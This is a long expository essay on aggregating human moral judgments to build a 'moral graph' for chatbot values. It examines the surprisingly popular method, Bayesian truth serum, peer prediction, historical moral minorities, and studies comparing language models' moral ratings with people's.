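With only two answers, this formula always picks the same winner as comparing the actual and predicted shares.

With these predictions, curiosity needs only about 21% of the votes to win, or 4 out of 15. This low threshold lets a perceptive minority win, but it also lets careless answers win. Suppose all 15 raters think discipline is wiser and expect 20% of others to choose curiosity. If each has a 14% chance of giving the opposite of her usual answer, as on the hard questions in the kidney study, there is about a 15% chance that at least four will choose curiosity and so decide the edge. Under a majority rule, eight would have to answer carelessly, which would almost never happen.

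More raters would reduce this risk, because the share of slips would settle near 14%, below the predicted 20%. A project would need at least 50 raters for the edge to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the 18-point gap between 40% and 22% from random variation. That is more than three times as many raters as an average edge could have had in the 2024 trial.

The example uses a choice between two stories because raters who habitually say yes would distort the results of the trial's original question. Suppose 15% of raters say yes to every story, everyone else rejects the move, and raters predict on average that 10% will approve. "Yes" would be surprisingly popular, so the method would draw an arrow even though no rater who had considered the story supported it.

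## Rewarding honest answers that cannot be checked

The surprisingly popular method assumes that raters say what they think, but raters in a moral graph project have several reasons not to. Online participants usually get the same fee whatever they answer, so someone who skims the story and clicks yes earns more per hour than someone who reads it. Raters may also want to look good, and approve whichever value sounds kinder. Others may vote strategically. For example, a parent might think that curiosity improves on discipline but want the chatbot to recommend family harmony. She could reject the move from discipline to curiosity to help remove an arrow that would have raised curiosity's ranking against family harmony.

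People do lie when their answers have consequences. In the field experiment in *Paying for the Truth*, researchers asked farmers to report on their neighbours and said they would use the reports to award cash prizes. Farmers who were not paid for accuracy lied in favour of their family and friends.

If researchers had an answer key, they could pay for correct answers. Paying raters for agreeing with the majority instead makes conformity worse. A rater who thinks the parent in the story became wiser, but expects most others to disagree, loses money by saying so.

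In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show that this can happen even when nobody has seen anyone else's answer. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of its buyers and a poor one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied buyer will suspect the product is poor, but she should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer was satisfied. If she earns money for matching the next buyer's report, she will report that she was satisfied too.

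### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, who later helped to develop the surprisingly popular method, published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Raters give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. Each rater then receives two scores. The information score depends on which answer she gave:

information score = ln(actual share ÷ geometric mean of predicted shares)

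The geometric mean of *n* predictions is the *n*th root of their product. The prediction score depends on how accurate her predictions were:

prediction score = α × sum over all answers of [actual share × ln(her predicted share ÷ actual share)]

A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores less. The researchers choose the weight α.

Of the 15 raters who chose between the two opposite stories, six chose curiosity and nine chose discipline. If each of the six predicted that 25% of raters would choose curiosity, and each of the nine predicted 20%, they score as follows with α set at 1.

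| | Chose curiosity | Chose discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of predicted shares | 21.9% | 78.0% |
| Information score | +0.604 | −0.262 |
| Prediction score | −0.054 | −0.105 |
| Total per rater | +0.550 | −0.367 |

The six who gave the minority answer score higher because that answer was more common than predicted. Together they gain about 3.3 points and the other nine lose the same amount, since the scores always add up to zero when α is 1. A project can add a fixed sum to everyone's payment so that nobody owes money.

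The nine would have earned more by choosing curiosity, but they could not have known that. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why each rater should expect her honest answer to score best. People treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about other people's. Suppose raters who favour curiosity think 30% of all raters favour it, those who favour discipline think 20% do, and each side knows roughly what the other will predict.

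A rater who favours curiosity then expects the average prediction for curiosity to be 23% (0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 20%). She believes the true share is 30%, so she expects curiosity to be more popular than predicted. A rater who favours discipline expects the average prediction for curiosity to be 22% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20%) but believes the true share is 20%. He therefore expects curiosity to be less popular than predicted and discipline to be more popular. Both should answer honestly, although only one of them can be right. Weaver and Prelec compare them to two students who disagree about an exam question but each do best to give the answer they believe.

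Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. In another equilibrium, all raters give the opposite of their real answer, adjust their predictions to match, and earn exactly what honest raters would. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of these methods, notes that some dishonest equilibria pay at least as well as honesty.

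The incentive can also be weak. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train language models, repeats two warnings from Prelec. Honest answers lose their advantage when everyone already knows how common each opinion is, and when people give the same answer for different reasons. A project that published its votes as they came in would have the first problem. The second may already affect moral graphs, since raters can say no to a transition for different reasons.

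The same work describes a group of answers that all settled on one option while the predictions still allowed for others, which earned the group generous scores. Raters who habitually say yes could benefit in the same way. If every rater says yes and the predictions for yes average 70%, each gets an information score of ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. With α at 1, the penalty for inaccurate predictions cancels this gain, but a project that paid only the information score would reward raters for habitually saying yes.

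### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues had a different solution, which they called peer prediction. The buyer reports only her own experience. The organiser turns her report into a forecast of what another buyer will report, and pays her according to how good the forecast was. The forecast gives the other buyer a 71% chance of being satisfied if she reports satisfaction, and 54% if she reports dissatisfaction.

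The dissatisfied buyer's payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. She really thinks the chance is 54%, so she expects to score −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies, and she no longer has a reason to side with the likely majority.

To make these forecasts, the organiser has to know how often good and poor products satisfy people. For a moral graph, the organiser would have to know how often raters approve of real gains in wisdom and how often they approve of false ones, and nobody knows these rates. The truth serum doesn't need them because it asks raters for predictions.

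The scoring method is also vulnerable to collusion. If all buyers reported satisfaction regardless of their experience, each would score ln(0.71), or −0.34, which is higher than any of them could expect by answering honestly.

A later variant doesn't require raters to make predictions or the organiser to have prior knowledge. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed it in 2013 for questions with two possible answers, and *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended it to questions with more. Two raters judge the same story, and each also judges a story that the other doesn't see. Each rater earns a point if they agree on the shared story and loses a point if their answers on their separate stories match. The penalty offsets agreement that would arise by chance.

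In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, two honest raters both say yes to the same item 40% of the time and both say no 30% of the time, so they agree 70% of the time. Each says yes to 55% of items, so their answers on different items match about 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). An honest rater earns the difference, about 0.2 points on average. A rater who always says yes matches the other rater 55% of the time, whether the items are the same or different, and so earns nothing on average.

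This suits a moral graph because the 2024 trial already asked each person to judge three stories. Raters wouldn't have to think about how popular each value is, and thinking about that might influence their votes. Shnayder and colleagues also prefer to avoid asking for predictions because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

But the method rewards any rule that raters share, including one that has nothing to do with the question. Suppose half the stories included a friend who gives advice, and everyone approved those stories and rejected the rest. Raters' answers would always match on shared stories and match half the time on separate ones, so they would earn 0.5 points instead of 0.2. Shnayder and colleagues discuss this problem, which Gao and others had raised. They also discuss a suggested remedy, checking some answers against the truth, but that isn't possible for moral questions.

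All these methods also assume that raters care only about the payment. A rater who thinks abortion is murder, and believes her vote will affect what a chatbot tells pregnant women, is unlikely to change that vote for a small bonus.

### Experiments with truth serum payments

The clearest successes come from questions where researchers could detect a false answer. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names, products and scientific terms they recognised, and invented a third of the items. Among 117 students, those paid a flat fee claimed to recognise 24% of the invented items, compared with 13% for those whose pay depended on the information score. When participants also earned 25 cents for every item they claimed to know, the figures were 55% for the flat-fee group and 16% for the group paid by score.

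In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) found that the truth serum also made people more honest in large online surveys where the researchers knew how honest answers should be distributed, as with coin flips. Paying the farmers based on peer prediction made their reports about as accurate as paying them based on checks of those reports.

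Results for opinions are much less encouraging. In 2021 Philipp Schoenegger tested the truth serum on seven items from experimental philosophy, a field that surveys people about philosophical questions. The items covered topics including the permissibility of torture, moral responsibility and determinism. On four items, people who could earn a truth serum bonus answered significantly differently from people paid an ordinary fee. The answers didn't all shift in the same direction, and since nobody knew the honest answers, the differences couldn't show that people had become more truthful.

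The bonus group had also spent time predicting other people's answers and could expect to earn more. To separate these ingredients, Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, ran a larger study in 2022, after reviewers had approved the plan. They assigned 706 people in Britain to four groups:

- an ordinary fee
- the fee plus a possible £1 bonus for "quality" answers
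- the fee, with a prediction to make alongside each answer
- the full truth serum, with predictions and a possible £1 bonus for truthfulness

The truth serum group did not differ significantly from the group paid the ordinary fee on any of the seven items. The modesty item narrowly missed the threshold of 0.007, with a *p*-value of 0.007006. The average effect was 0.087 on a scale where 0.1 counts as small, compared with 0.117 in 2021. In the review record, Ostojic's *Reassessing the use of the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), the statistical reviewer Zoltan Dienes pointed out that the study was too small to detect every effect of interest and asked the researchers to reserve judgment, which they did.

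In the completed study of the Bayesian Truth Serum's ingredients, comparisons between them were inconclusive. Having participants make predictions as they answered changed their answers to one item, on the nature of truth, and the bonus alone changed none. Ostojic's *Understanding the key ingredients of the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022) is the approval of this study's plan, not a separate experiment.

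Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, studied sensitive questions, which people have more reason to lie about. They asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." One group received a regular fee. Two others could also earn truth serum bonuses, and one of these received its first bonus halfway through, to show that the researchers would pay.

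Neville and Williams expected the truth serum to make people admit to more prejudice, but agreement fell. On a scale from 10 to 50, average agreement was 25.0 with the regular fee, 23.1 with the truth serum and 22.9 with the truth serum and early payment. The truth serum lowered agreement by 0.36 standard deviations compared with the regular fee, and the early payment made no detectable difference.

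They offer two explanations. People who knew an algorithm would examine their answers may have tried harder to look good, or they may have thought more carefully and rejected statements they would otherwise have accepted.

The results would also fit a drop in yes-saying. Answers to four statements changed significantly. On three of them, agreeing counted as the undesirable answer, and the truth serum groups agreed less. On the fourth, "Men are not particularly discriminated against", disagreeing counted as the undesirable answer, yet the same groups again agreed less. One reversed statement is too few to settle the matter, but Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), in *Incentives in surveys*, also found that the truth serum helped against the lazy habit of accepting default answers. It had no effect on ordinary questions about health and well-being, but when the researchers filled in a default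 answer beforehand, it reduced the default's influence on the well-being questions.

In most of these experiments, participants knew only that an algorithm would reward honesty, so that promise may have affected their answers more than the payment formula did. Weaver and Prelec tested the payments without the promise on 27 people, who saw how much they earned after each answer but not why. They made fewer false claims as the survey went on. They had 60 items to learn from, but a rater who judges three stories would have little chance to learn.

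A moral graph project could use decoy transitions, stories that nobody should approve, in the same way as the invented items. It would pay a random half of its raters by the truth serum and compare how often each half approved a decoy. If approval fell from 24% to 13% under the truth serum, as claims about invented items did, about 190 raters in each half would be enough to detect the difference.

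### Honest answers and correct answers

The truth serum worked poorly on three of Weaver and Prelec's invented items. One was "interjunction", supposedly a term from language arts, which 54% of participants still claimed to recognise. They had probably mistaken it for "interjection", so they were already answering honestly and paying them to be honest couldn't correct the mistake.

Moral prejudice can be just as sincere. If Neville and Williams's prediction had come true, more people would have agreed that some groups are inferior to others. The researchers would rightly have counted this as a success, since they wanted to know what people think. But a company that trained a chatbot on those answers would have a more accurate record of its raters' prejudices without having made the chatbot wiser.

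The six raters who chose curiosity earned more than the nine who chose discipline, but this isn't evidence that they were wiser. If 40% of raters privately thought that a woman becomes wiser when she learns to obey her husband, and the predictions were the same as before, those raters would also earn 0.55 points each. The formula uses only answers and predictions, so a high score doesn't show whether a privately held view is an insight or a prejudice.

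The surprisingly popular method uses nearly the same comparison to pick an answer, but it also assumes that people choose an answer more often when it is true. The truth serum assumes only that a person's own opinion is linked to her estimate of other people's opinions, which is true of prejudices as well as insights.

Truth serum payments could therefore help with careless yes-saying and perhaps with small temptations to lie. They would not correct a parent who sincerely overrates the value she holds, or a rater convinced by a vivid story, because both would be reporting what they believe, which is what the payments reward.

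## Would these methods have recognised moral minorities?

Many moral views that nearly everyone now holds once belonged to a minority. If crowd methods can find moral insight, they ought to have found it in those cases, so past changes of opinion offer a rough test.

Polls based on representative samples date only from the 1930s, so we can't test these methods on the earliest cases. There are no figures for how many people opposed slavery in 1800, or for how many others they expected to agree with them. For some later moral changes, there are at least votes or polls.

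| View | Earlier support | Later support |
|---|---|---|
| Women should vote in national elections (Swiss men, in referendums) | 33% in 1959 | 66% in 1971 |
| Black and white children should attend the same schools (white Americans) | 30% in 1942, 49% in 1956 | 86% in 1977 |
| Approval of marriage between Black and white people (Americans) | 4% in 1958 | 94% in 2021 |

A majority vote would have rejected all three views in the earlier years. Even in New York, 54% of people in 1964 thought the civil rights movement was moving too fast, according to a New York Times poll cited in The Nation's *White Noise in the ‘Conversation’ About Race*.

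Building a moral graph would have meant asking white parents instead whether a parent who came to favour mixed schools had become wiser. Some opponents of mixed schools might have said yes, since people can admire a change they haven't made themselves. But nobody asked them. Even PageRank, which raised the ranking of Informed Autonomy in the 2024 trial, needs a majority for each arrow in the graph.

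The surprisingly popular method could have overruled these majorities, but only if people had underestimated the minority's size. For interracial marriage in 1958, the average guess of the share who approved would have had to be below 4%. No such guesses seem to exist for any of the early figures in the table, so nobody can say what the method would have returned.

The method might have recognised the minority who supported mixed schools. People's impressions of public opinion can lag behind changes in it, and white support for mixed schools was growing by nearly 1.5 percentage points a year. If people's guesses were ten years out of date, the average guess in 1956 would have been about 34%, 15 points below the true figure of 49%. The method would then have chosen mixed schools, while a majority vote would still have narrowly rejected them. But the same lag would favour any view that is gaining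 support, including the view that immigrants should be expelled.

A loud minority faces the opposite problem. Abolitionists published newspapers, gave lectures and petitioned legislatures, so their neighbours may well have overestimated their numbers. If so, the method would have counted against the abolitionists, however good their arguments.

### Hidden majorities

Where researchers did record both people's opinions and their beliefs about others' opinions, they often found pluralistic ignorance, in which people are wrong about what most of their own group thinks. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) summarises a well-known example from a 1975 article by the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman. In 1968, most white Americans substantially overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. Only a minority favoured strict segregation, and people often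 estimated that minority at twice its real size or more. Whites who favoured segregation overestimated how many agreed with them, and those who opposed it underestimated their own numbers.

*Barriers to the Racial Integration of Neighborhoods*, based on a 1976 study of Detroit, describes a similar mistake. Most white residents were willing to accept Black neighbours and to stay in mixed areas, but they didn't know that other whites' values had changed. According to the study, this ignorance helped segregation persist, because people who expect their neighbours to leave have a reason to leave first.

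Bursztyn and colleagues give the most precise figures. In 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. The men said anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. Support was 87%, but the average guess was 63%. In a national survey of about 1,500 men the next year, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated the level of support.

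The surprisingly popular answer follows directly from these comparisons.

| Group and view | Actual support | Expected support | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans, 1968: strict segregation | A minority | Often double or more | Reject strict segregation |
| White Detroiters, 1976: accepting Black neighbours | Most | Too low | Accept them |
| Young married men in Riyadh, 2017: letting women work outside the home | 87% | 63% | Let them |
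| Young married Saudi men, 2018: the same | 82% | Too low in 92% of guesses | Let them |

In every row, the method gives the answer that is now widely accepted, but a secret ballot would have given the same one. Most people already held that view privately, so counting votes would have been enough to find it. The predictions show only that the result would have surprised people.

In the national survey, Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment to check whether the Saudi men were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, which would have made the guesses more accurate than the votes. Some participants saw a list of statements that included the one about women's work, others saw the list without it, and all of them reported only how many statements they agreed with. The difference between the two averages implied 80% support, almost the same as the direct question had found.

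The guesses were probably too low because men seldom talked about the subject. In another national survey, men who often discussed it with male friends and relatives were nearly right about other men's views, while those who rarely discussed it were badly wrong. So the size of the surprise depended on how much people had talked, which has no bearing on whether women should be free to work. If all the men had heard the result and then voted again, their predictions would have matched the vote, and no answer would have been surprisingly popular.

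Learning the result did change people's behaviour. Bursztyn and colleagues told half of the men in Riyadh how their group had voted. Among the men who were told, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service instead of taking a gift card, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. Asking for predictions can therefore be useful even when it doesn't change the verdict, because it reveals who is keeping quiet for fear of a majority that doesn't exist.

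The result also depends on which question people answer. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The students also underestimated support for women working, but the pattern was markedly different on three questions about how it affects families. The software that writes a moral graph's cards would have to choose between such questions.

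People also make this mistake outside conservative societies. PsyPost reports that American participants in Isenberg and Brauer (2024) underestimated agreement with statements in favour of diversity and overestimated agreement with statements against it, so support for diversity is again the surprisingly popular view. Age, gender, race and region made little difference. Isenberg and Brauer suggest that news coverage contributes, because it often features acts of discrimination and rarely mentions how many people support inclusion.

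A minority can also be larger than people think without being a majority. The surprisingly popular method is designed for this case and does change the result. But if 30% of people hold a view when everyone expected 20%, we learn something about public opinion. The difference is evidence of moral insight only if those people hold the view because they noticed something that others missed.

### How philosophers' moral views compare with predictions

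Philosophers have supplied an unusually full set of votes and predictions on moral questions. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers from 99 leading departments on 30 questions, and a second survey that asked philosophers to predict the results. The second survey drew 727 responses, but the published averages come only from the 216 respondents in those same departments. Respondents had no financial reason to predict well. Bourget and Chalmers say in an early note on the findings, *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, that they considered a prize for the best predictor but didn't want to encourage guessing.

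Five of the questions concern morality:

- whether there are moral facts (moral realism) or not
- whether moral judgments express beliefs that can be true or false (cognitivism) or something else, such as feelings
- whether sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily gives a person some motivation to do it (internalism) or not
- whether ethics is fundamentally about duties (deontology), outcomes (consequentialism) or character (virtue ethics)
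- whether one ought to switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five

The last column below is a new calculation from Bourget and Chalmers's averages, because they didn't look for surprisingly popular answers. All the percentages leave out "other" answers, such as "undecided", because respondents greatly underestimated how many colleagues would give them. The 2020 figures come from Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. They cover departments comparable to those in the original survey and are rescaled in the same way.

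| View | Predicted, 2009 | Actual, 2009 | Actual, 2020 | Surprisingly popular in 2009? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 52.9% | 67.0% | 69.9% | Yes |
| Cognitivism | 60.1% | 79.5% | 78.3% | Yes |
| Internalism about motivation | 54.0% | 54.0% | 47.1% | Tie |
| Deontology | 34.4% | 38.3% | 36.3% | Yes, narrowly |
| Virtue ethics | 24.1% | 26.9% | 29.4% | Close second |
| Consequentialism | 41.5% | 34.9% | 34.4% | No |
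| Switching the trolley | 70.5% | 89.9% | 84.8% | Yes |

The surprisingly popular views are moral realism, cognitivism, deontology and switching the trolley. Each was already the most common answer to its question, so a plain count of the votes would have picked the same views, even for deontology, where philosophers had expected consequentialism to lead.

The choice between deontology and virtue ethics depends on whether the predicted share is subtracted from the actual share or divided into it. Deontology exceeded its predicted share by 3.9 percentage points and virtue ethics by 2.8, but division, which the truth serum uses, gives about 1.11 or 1.12 for both. Prelec and colleagues' formula for questions with three answers needs each person's own vote and predictions, which the averages don't contain.

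Specialists were less evenly divided. Among philosophers who worked on normative ethics, the field that covers this question, 50% favoured deontology and 17% virtue ethics, compared with 36% and 29% of other philosophers. The specialists may have understood the question better, or people who already favoured deontology may have been more likely to enter the field.

The leading view was more popular than predicted on 23 of the 30 questions. On another five, predictions were within 1.2 points of the result. Only two minority views were clearly more popular than predicted, and neither is a moral view. One was rationalism, roughly the view that reason can give us knowledge without experience (44% against a predicted 34%). The other was the view that the mind isn't entirely physical (32% against a predicted 28%).

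The habit of guessing a fairly even split, which weakened the method on general knowledge questions, could produce this pattern. When people guess this way, large majorities turn out larger than predicted and small minorities smaller. Scepticism about the external world had 5% support and a predicted 14%. Only 10% of philosophers with a view on the trolley problem would not divert the trolley, but the average prediction was 30%. The method would probably also reject the view of a moral pioneer with 5% of the public behind her, because guesses can't go below zero and a few guesses of 20% or 30% are enough to pull the average above 5%.

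Philosophers who held the underestimated views were also somewhat better at predicting their colleagues' answers in general. This was true of those who would switch the trolley, of cognitivists and, more weakly, of moral realists. People on the surprisingly popular side therefore knew more about other philosophers, but they weren't necessarily better judges of right and wrong.

If surprisingly popular views are more likely to be true, and philosophers gradually find the truth, those views should have gained support by 2020. Moral realism did, but cognitivism, deontology and switching the trolley all lost some. This is weak evidence either way, because philosophers seldom change their minds. Among people who answered both surveys, most views gained or lost less than two percentage points.

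The five-point drop in support for switching the trolley is hard to interpret and may not reflect a change of mind. The 2020 survey added a question about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, and support for switching differed by about 12 points depending on which of the two questions came first.

Bourget and Chalmers do not treat a view's popularity as evidence for it, since philosophers may not converge on the truth as scientists do. They are more interested in how beliefs about popularity shape debate. A philosopher may accept a distinction but leave it out of an article because she thinks most of her colleagues reject it, and most of them may be doing the same. The Saudi men similarly underestimated how many of their peers agreed with them.

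### Moral truths that couldn't have been otherwise

The proof behind the surprisingly popular method compares how many people choose an answer when it is true with how many would choose it if it were false. Philadelphia could have been the capital of Pennsylvania, so we can ask how people would have voted if it were. But many philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary. On their view, if slavery is wrong, it is wrong in every possible world where it involves the same cruelty and domination, so the comparison would lack a world in which slavery is acceptable.

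One reply is that the method needs people to be uncertain, and people can be uncertain about a necessary truth. For example, 1,001 is necessarily not prime, because it equals 7 × 11 × 13. Someone who hasn't worked this out can still estimate how many people would say "prime" if it were prime and how many would say so if it weren't. Those who have found the factors can guess that many others will miss them.

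The same calculation is possible for slavery. Suppose people in some past society think that 30% of them would call slavery wrong if it is wrong, and 10% would if it isn't. On average they think there is a 40% chance that it is wrong. Their average prediction is then

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%.

If 30% actually call it wrong, the abolitionists win easily.

This reply deals with necessity, but not with the harder problem of how moral truth could affect the vote. In arithmetic, the truth clearly affects the vote, because people who do the division find the factors. But if people get their views on slavery entirely from their parents and their economic interests, 30% will oppose it whether or not it is wrong. Any gap between prediction and vote would then come from people misjudging their neighbours' views, as it did in Riyadh. Anyone who uses the method on a moral question therefore has to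 explain how people come to notice the right answer.

A minority's better judgment is easiest to explain when a moral disagreement rests on facts that some people are better placed to know. In May 1968, Gallup asked Americans how well Black people were treated in their community. Among white respondents, 73% said the same as white people, while 64% of Black respondents said "not very well" or "badly". If one respondent in ten had been Black, between 66% and 69% of the sample would have answered "the same", and a majority vote would have gone against the people with first-hand experience.

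Asking people to predict others' answers might have reversed that result. Suppose 67% of people answer "the same" and expect 85% to agree, while the others, who know how white people see the matter, expect 70% to give that answer. The average prediction is about 80%, well above the actual 67%, so the minority's answer wins. Gallup's question resembles the one about Philadelphia, but the answer only establishes how people were treated. Someone could accept that Black people were treated badly and still think they deserved it, and knowing more about local conditions would not settle that disagreement.

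For disputed questions, Prelec and colleagues recommend asking what is more likely "given current evidence". The moral equivalent would be asking what today's arguments support. People in a society where almost nobody has heard a slave's account of slavery could answer that question honestly and still get it wrong.

### When the hidden view is a bigoted one

Suppose 8% of people think that one race should have fewer rights, but people predict, on average, that 4% think so. The bigoted view is twice as popular as predicted, so the method selects it over the view that the other 92% hold.

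In a group of 15 raters, a single bigot would be enough, since one vote in 15 is 7%.

Bigoted views could easily be underestimated in this way, because people hide views they expect others to condemn, whether or not the condemnation is fair. Support for women working was partly hidden in Saudi Arabia, and racial prejudice is partly hidden where it is disreputable. The method favours both views because they are more common than people think.

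A project could require a minimum level of support, say 20%, before a minority view can win. That would exclude the bigots, but it would also exclude the 4% of Americans who approved of interracial marriage in 1958. Any minimum low enough to admit 4% would also admit 8%. The tendency to overestimate the size of small groups has the same drawback, because it makes both the bigots and the moral pioneers less likely to win.

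Someone therefore has to examine the view itself and the reasons people give for it. The method can still help a project find underestimated views, but whoever reads the reasons has to judge whether those views are wise.

### Who gets to vote

About 57% of South Carolina's population was enslaved in 1860. A poll of free adults would probably have found abolitionists to be a tiny minority, but a poll of everyone might have found a majority against slavery. The 1959 Swiss referendum on women's suffrage had the same defect, because only men could vote. In both cases, people who call the excluded group's view a minority view are accepting that group's exclusion from the count.

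Predictions can't make up for missing voters. If researchers survey only slaveholders, the votes and predictions both describe slaveholders, and the method returns whichever view is more common among them than they predicted. The method has no information about what the people they enslaved would have said.

Researchers have also left people out of surveys about how others should treat them. The General Social Survey's *racseg* question was whether white people have a right to keep Black people out of their neighbourhoods. In 1972, 40% of those who gave an opinion agreed. The researchers didn't ask 261 of the 1,613 respondents, apparently the Black ones. In their opinion surveys, Bursztyn and colleagues asked only men about women's work. That made sense for a study of what men think of other men, but asking only men would be a strange way to decide the matter itself.

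Smaller differences in who votes can also change a result. In the 2020 survey, virtue ethics was the most popular of the three approaches to ethics among the broader group of 1,785 philosophers, but the least popular in the departments comparable to those of 2009.

The moral graph trial used a sample matched to the national population, so it avoided the most obvious exclusions. But no children took part, even though one scenario was about how to treat a ten-year-old boy. Children might have had views on whether discipline or curiosity is wiser when a parent is worried about homework. Users in other countries had no vote either, although a model trained on the graph could advise them.

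### Choosing the cases with hindsight

Supporters of abolition, votes for women and interracial marriage come to mind as moral minorities because they won. Many other minorities were equally sure and lost, and some won only for a while. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and legalised it again in 1933. In 1925, someone listing vindicated moral minorities might have put temperance campaigners near the top.

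Any method that favours minorities will look good if it is tested only on minorities later judged to be right. A method that simply reversed every majority vote would get all the early figures on schools, marriage and women's votes right, but it would also have endorsed the baseless and bigoted views that most people of the period rejected.

A fairer test would use old surveys that asked people for their own opinions and for their predictions of other people's. Researchers would select every moral question in those surveys before checking how opinion later changed. They would then count how often the surprisingly popular answer and the majority answer each matched the view that prevailed. Questions on which the two methods agree, like all those in the table of hidden majorities, couldn't show which method is better.

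The test would need many questions. Prelec and colleagues simulated studies in which ideal respondents were right 75% of the time and a majority vote 86% of the time. Even then, a study with 50 questions and 30 respondents detected a significant advantage for their method only 40% of the time. Respondents to historical surveys would be less than ideal, and only the questions on which a minority did better than predicted would be useful.

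The test would also treat later opinion as the correct answer. People who think morality has improved since 1942 will find this reasonable for schools and marriage, but it can't be right in general, since today's majority may be wrong about things a minority already sees. The method would be most valuable in those cases, but nobody knows yet how they will turn out.

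## Language models as stand-ins for human raters

Collecting 50 votes in each direction on the 2024 trial's 100 edges would take 10,000 votes, more than six times as many as the trial could have produced. Covering all 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values would take 357,000. Simulated raters, which are language models asked to answer as human participants would, make it practical to collect this many votes. A simulated rater can also judge a move and its reverse in separate conversations, with no memory of its first answer. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists savings of time and money and fewer privacy problems among the attractions of simulated participants, but argues against using them.

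Researchers might use simulated raters to predict how people would vote, and they can check those predictions by asking some people. They might also replace people's votes with simulated ones, but then they have to justify leaving people out. Or they might want the model's own view of which value is wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute has sought funding for something close to this, AI systems that would evaluate the moral reasoning of stronger ones. A model's own view needn't match anyone else's, but it should at least stay the same when someone rephrases the question.

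### Agreement with the average

In 2023, researchers found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. A correlation with the average doesn't show whether a model captures minority views, though many took the result as a sign that models could replace participants. Suppose 70% of raters approve of half the stories in a trial and reject the rest, while the other 30% give the opposite answer every time. Average approval is then 70% for half the stories and 30% for the others. If a model always gives the majority's answer, its ratings correlate perfectly with those averages but are the opposite of the minority's on every story.

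Ratings can also be highly correlated and still differ greatly. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people. The ratings were highly correlated, but they clearly differed in 52 of 60 situations.

Schröder and colleagues repeated the 2023 comparison with 30 of the scenarios and 374 Americans, then changed a few words in each scenario. On a scale from −4 to 4, people rated cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 and "to shave him" at +0.48. GPT-4o-mini rated them at −3.90 and −3.82. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between people's ratings and those of each of four models fell from at least 0.97 to between 0.46 and 0.64 after the rewording. These are old models, and newer ones may well distinguish shaming from shaving. But any simulated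 rater for a moral graph should pass a similar test, because a reversed transition uses many of the same words to describe the opposite change.

Models can also reach the same verdict as people while attributing different motives to the person being judged. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b judge a doctor who had either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. Like people, the models generally rated the doctor who reported it more favorably. People didn't think this doctor was any keener to help others, and suspected more hostility (up 0.66 on a six-point scale). All five models rated the doctor's wish to help as stronger, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and their hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently.

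Transition stories are mostly about someone's reasons, so this difference could affect wisdom judgments. A human rater might suspect that the parent who discovered curiosity was just tired of arguing about homework. A model that assumes good motives is more likely to accept the narrator's explanation.

More recent models also agree with one another more than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and to models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Each of these three models matched the human majority's verdict 88–89% of the time. They agreed with one another 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the human annotators.

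People and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In everyday cases, annotators picked the moral principles, such as harm or honesty, behind a verdict of "wrong". On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap was 0.69 among the three models, 0.42 among people, and 0.35 between people and models. The human figures come from a pool of only five annotators, so a larger group might have differed even more.

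### Missing disagreement

Models match people best on questions where people hardly disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 51,776 human judgments. They put each dilemma to ten models as many times as people had answered it. The share of answers calling the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points for the GPT models, which came closest, and 28 for the Claude models.

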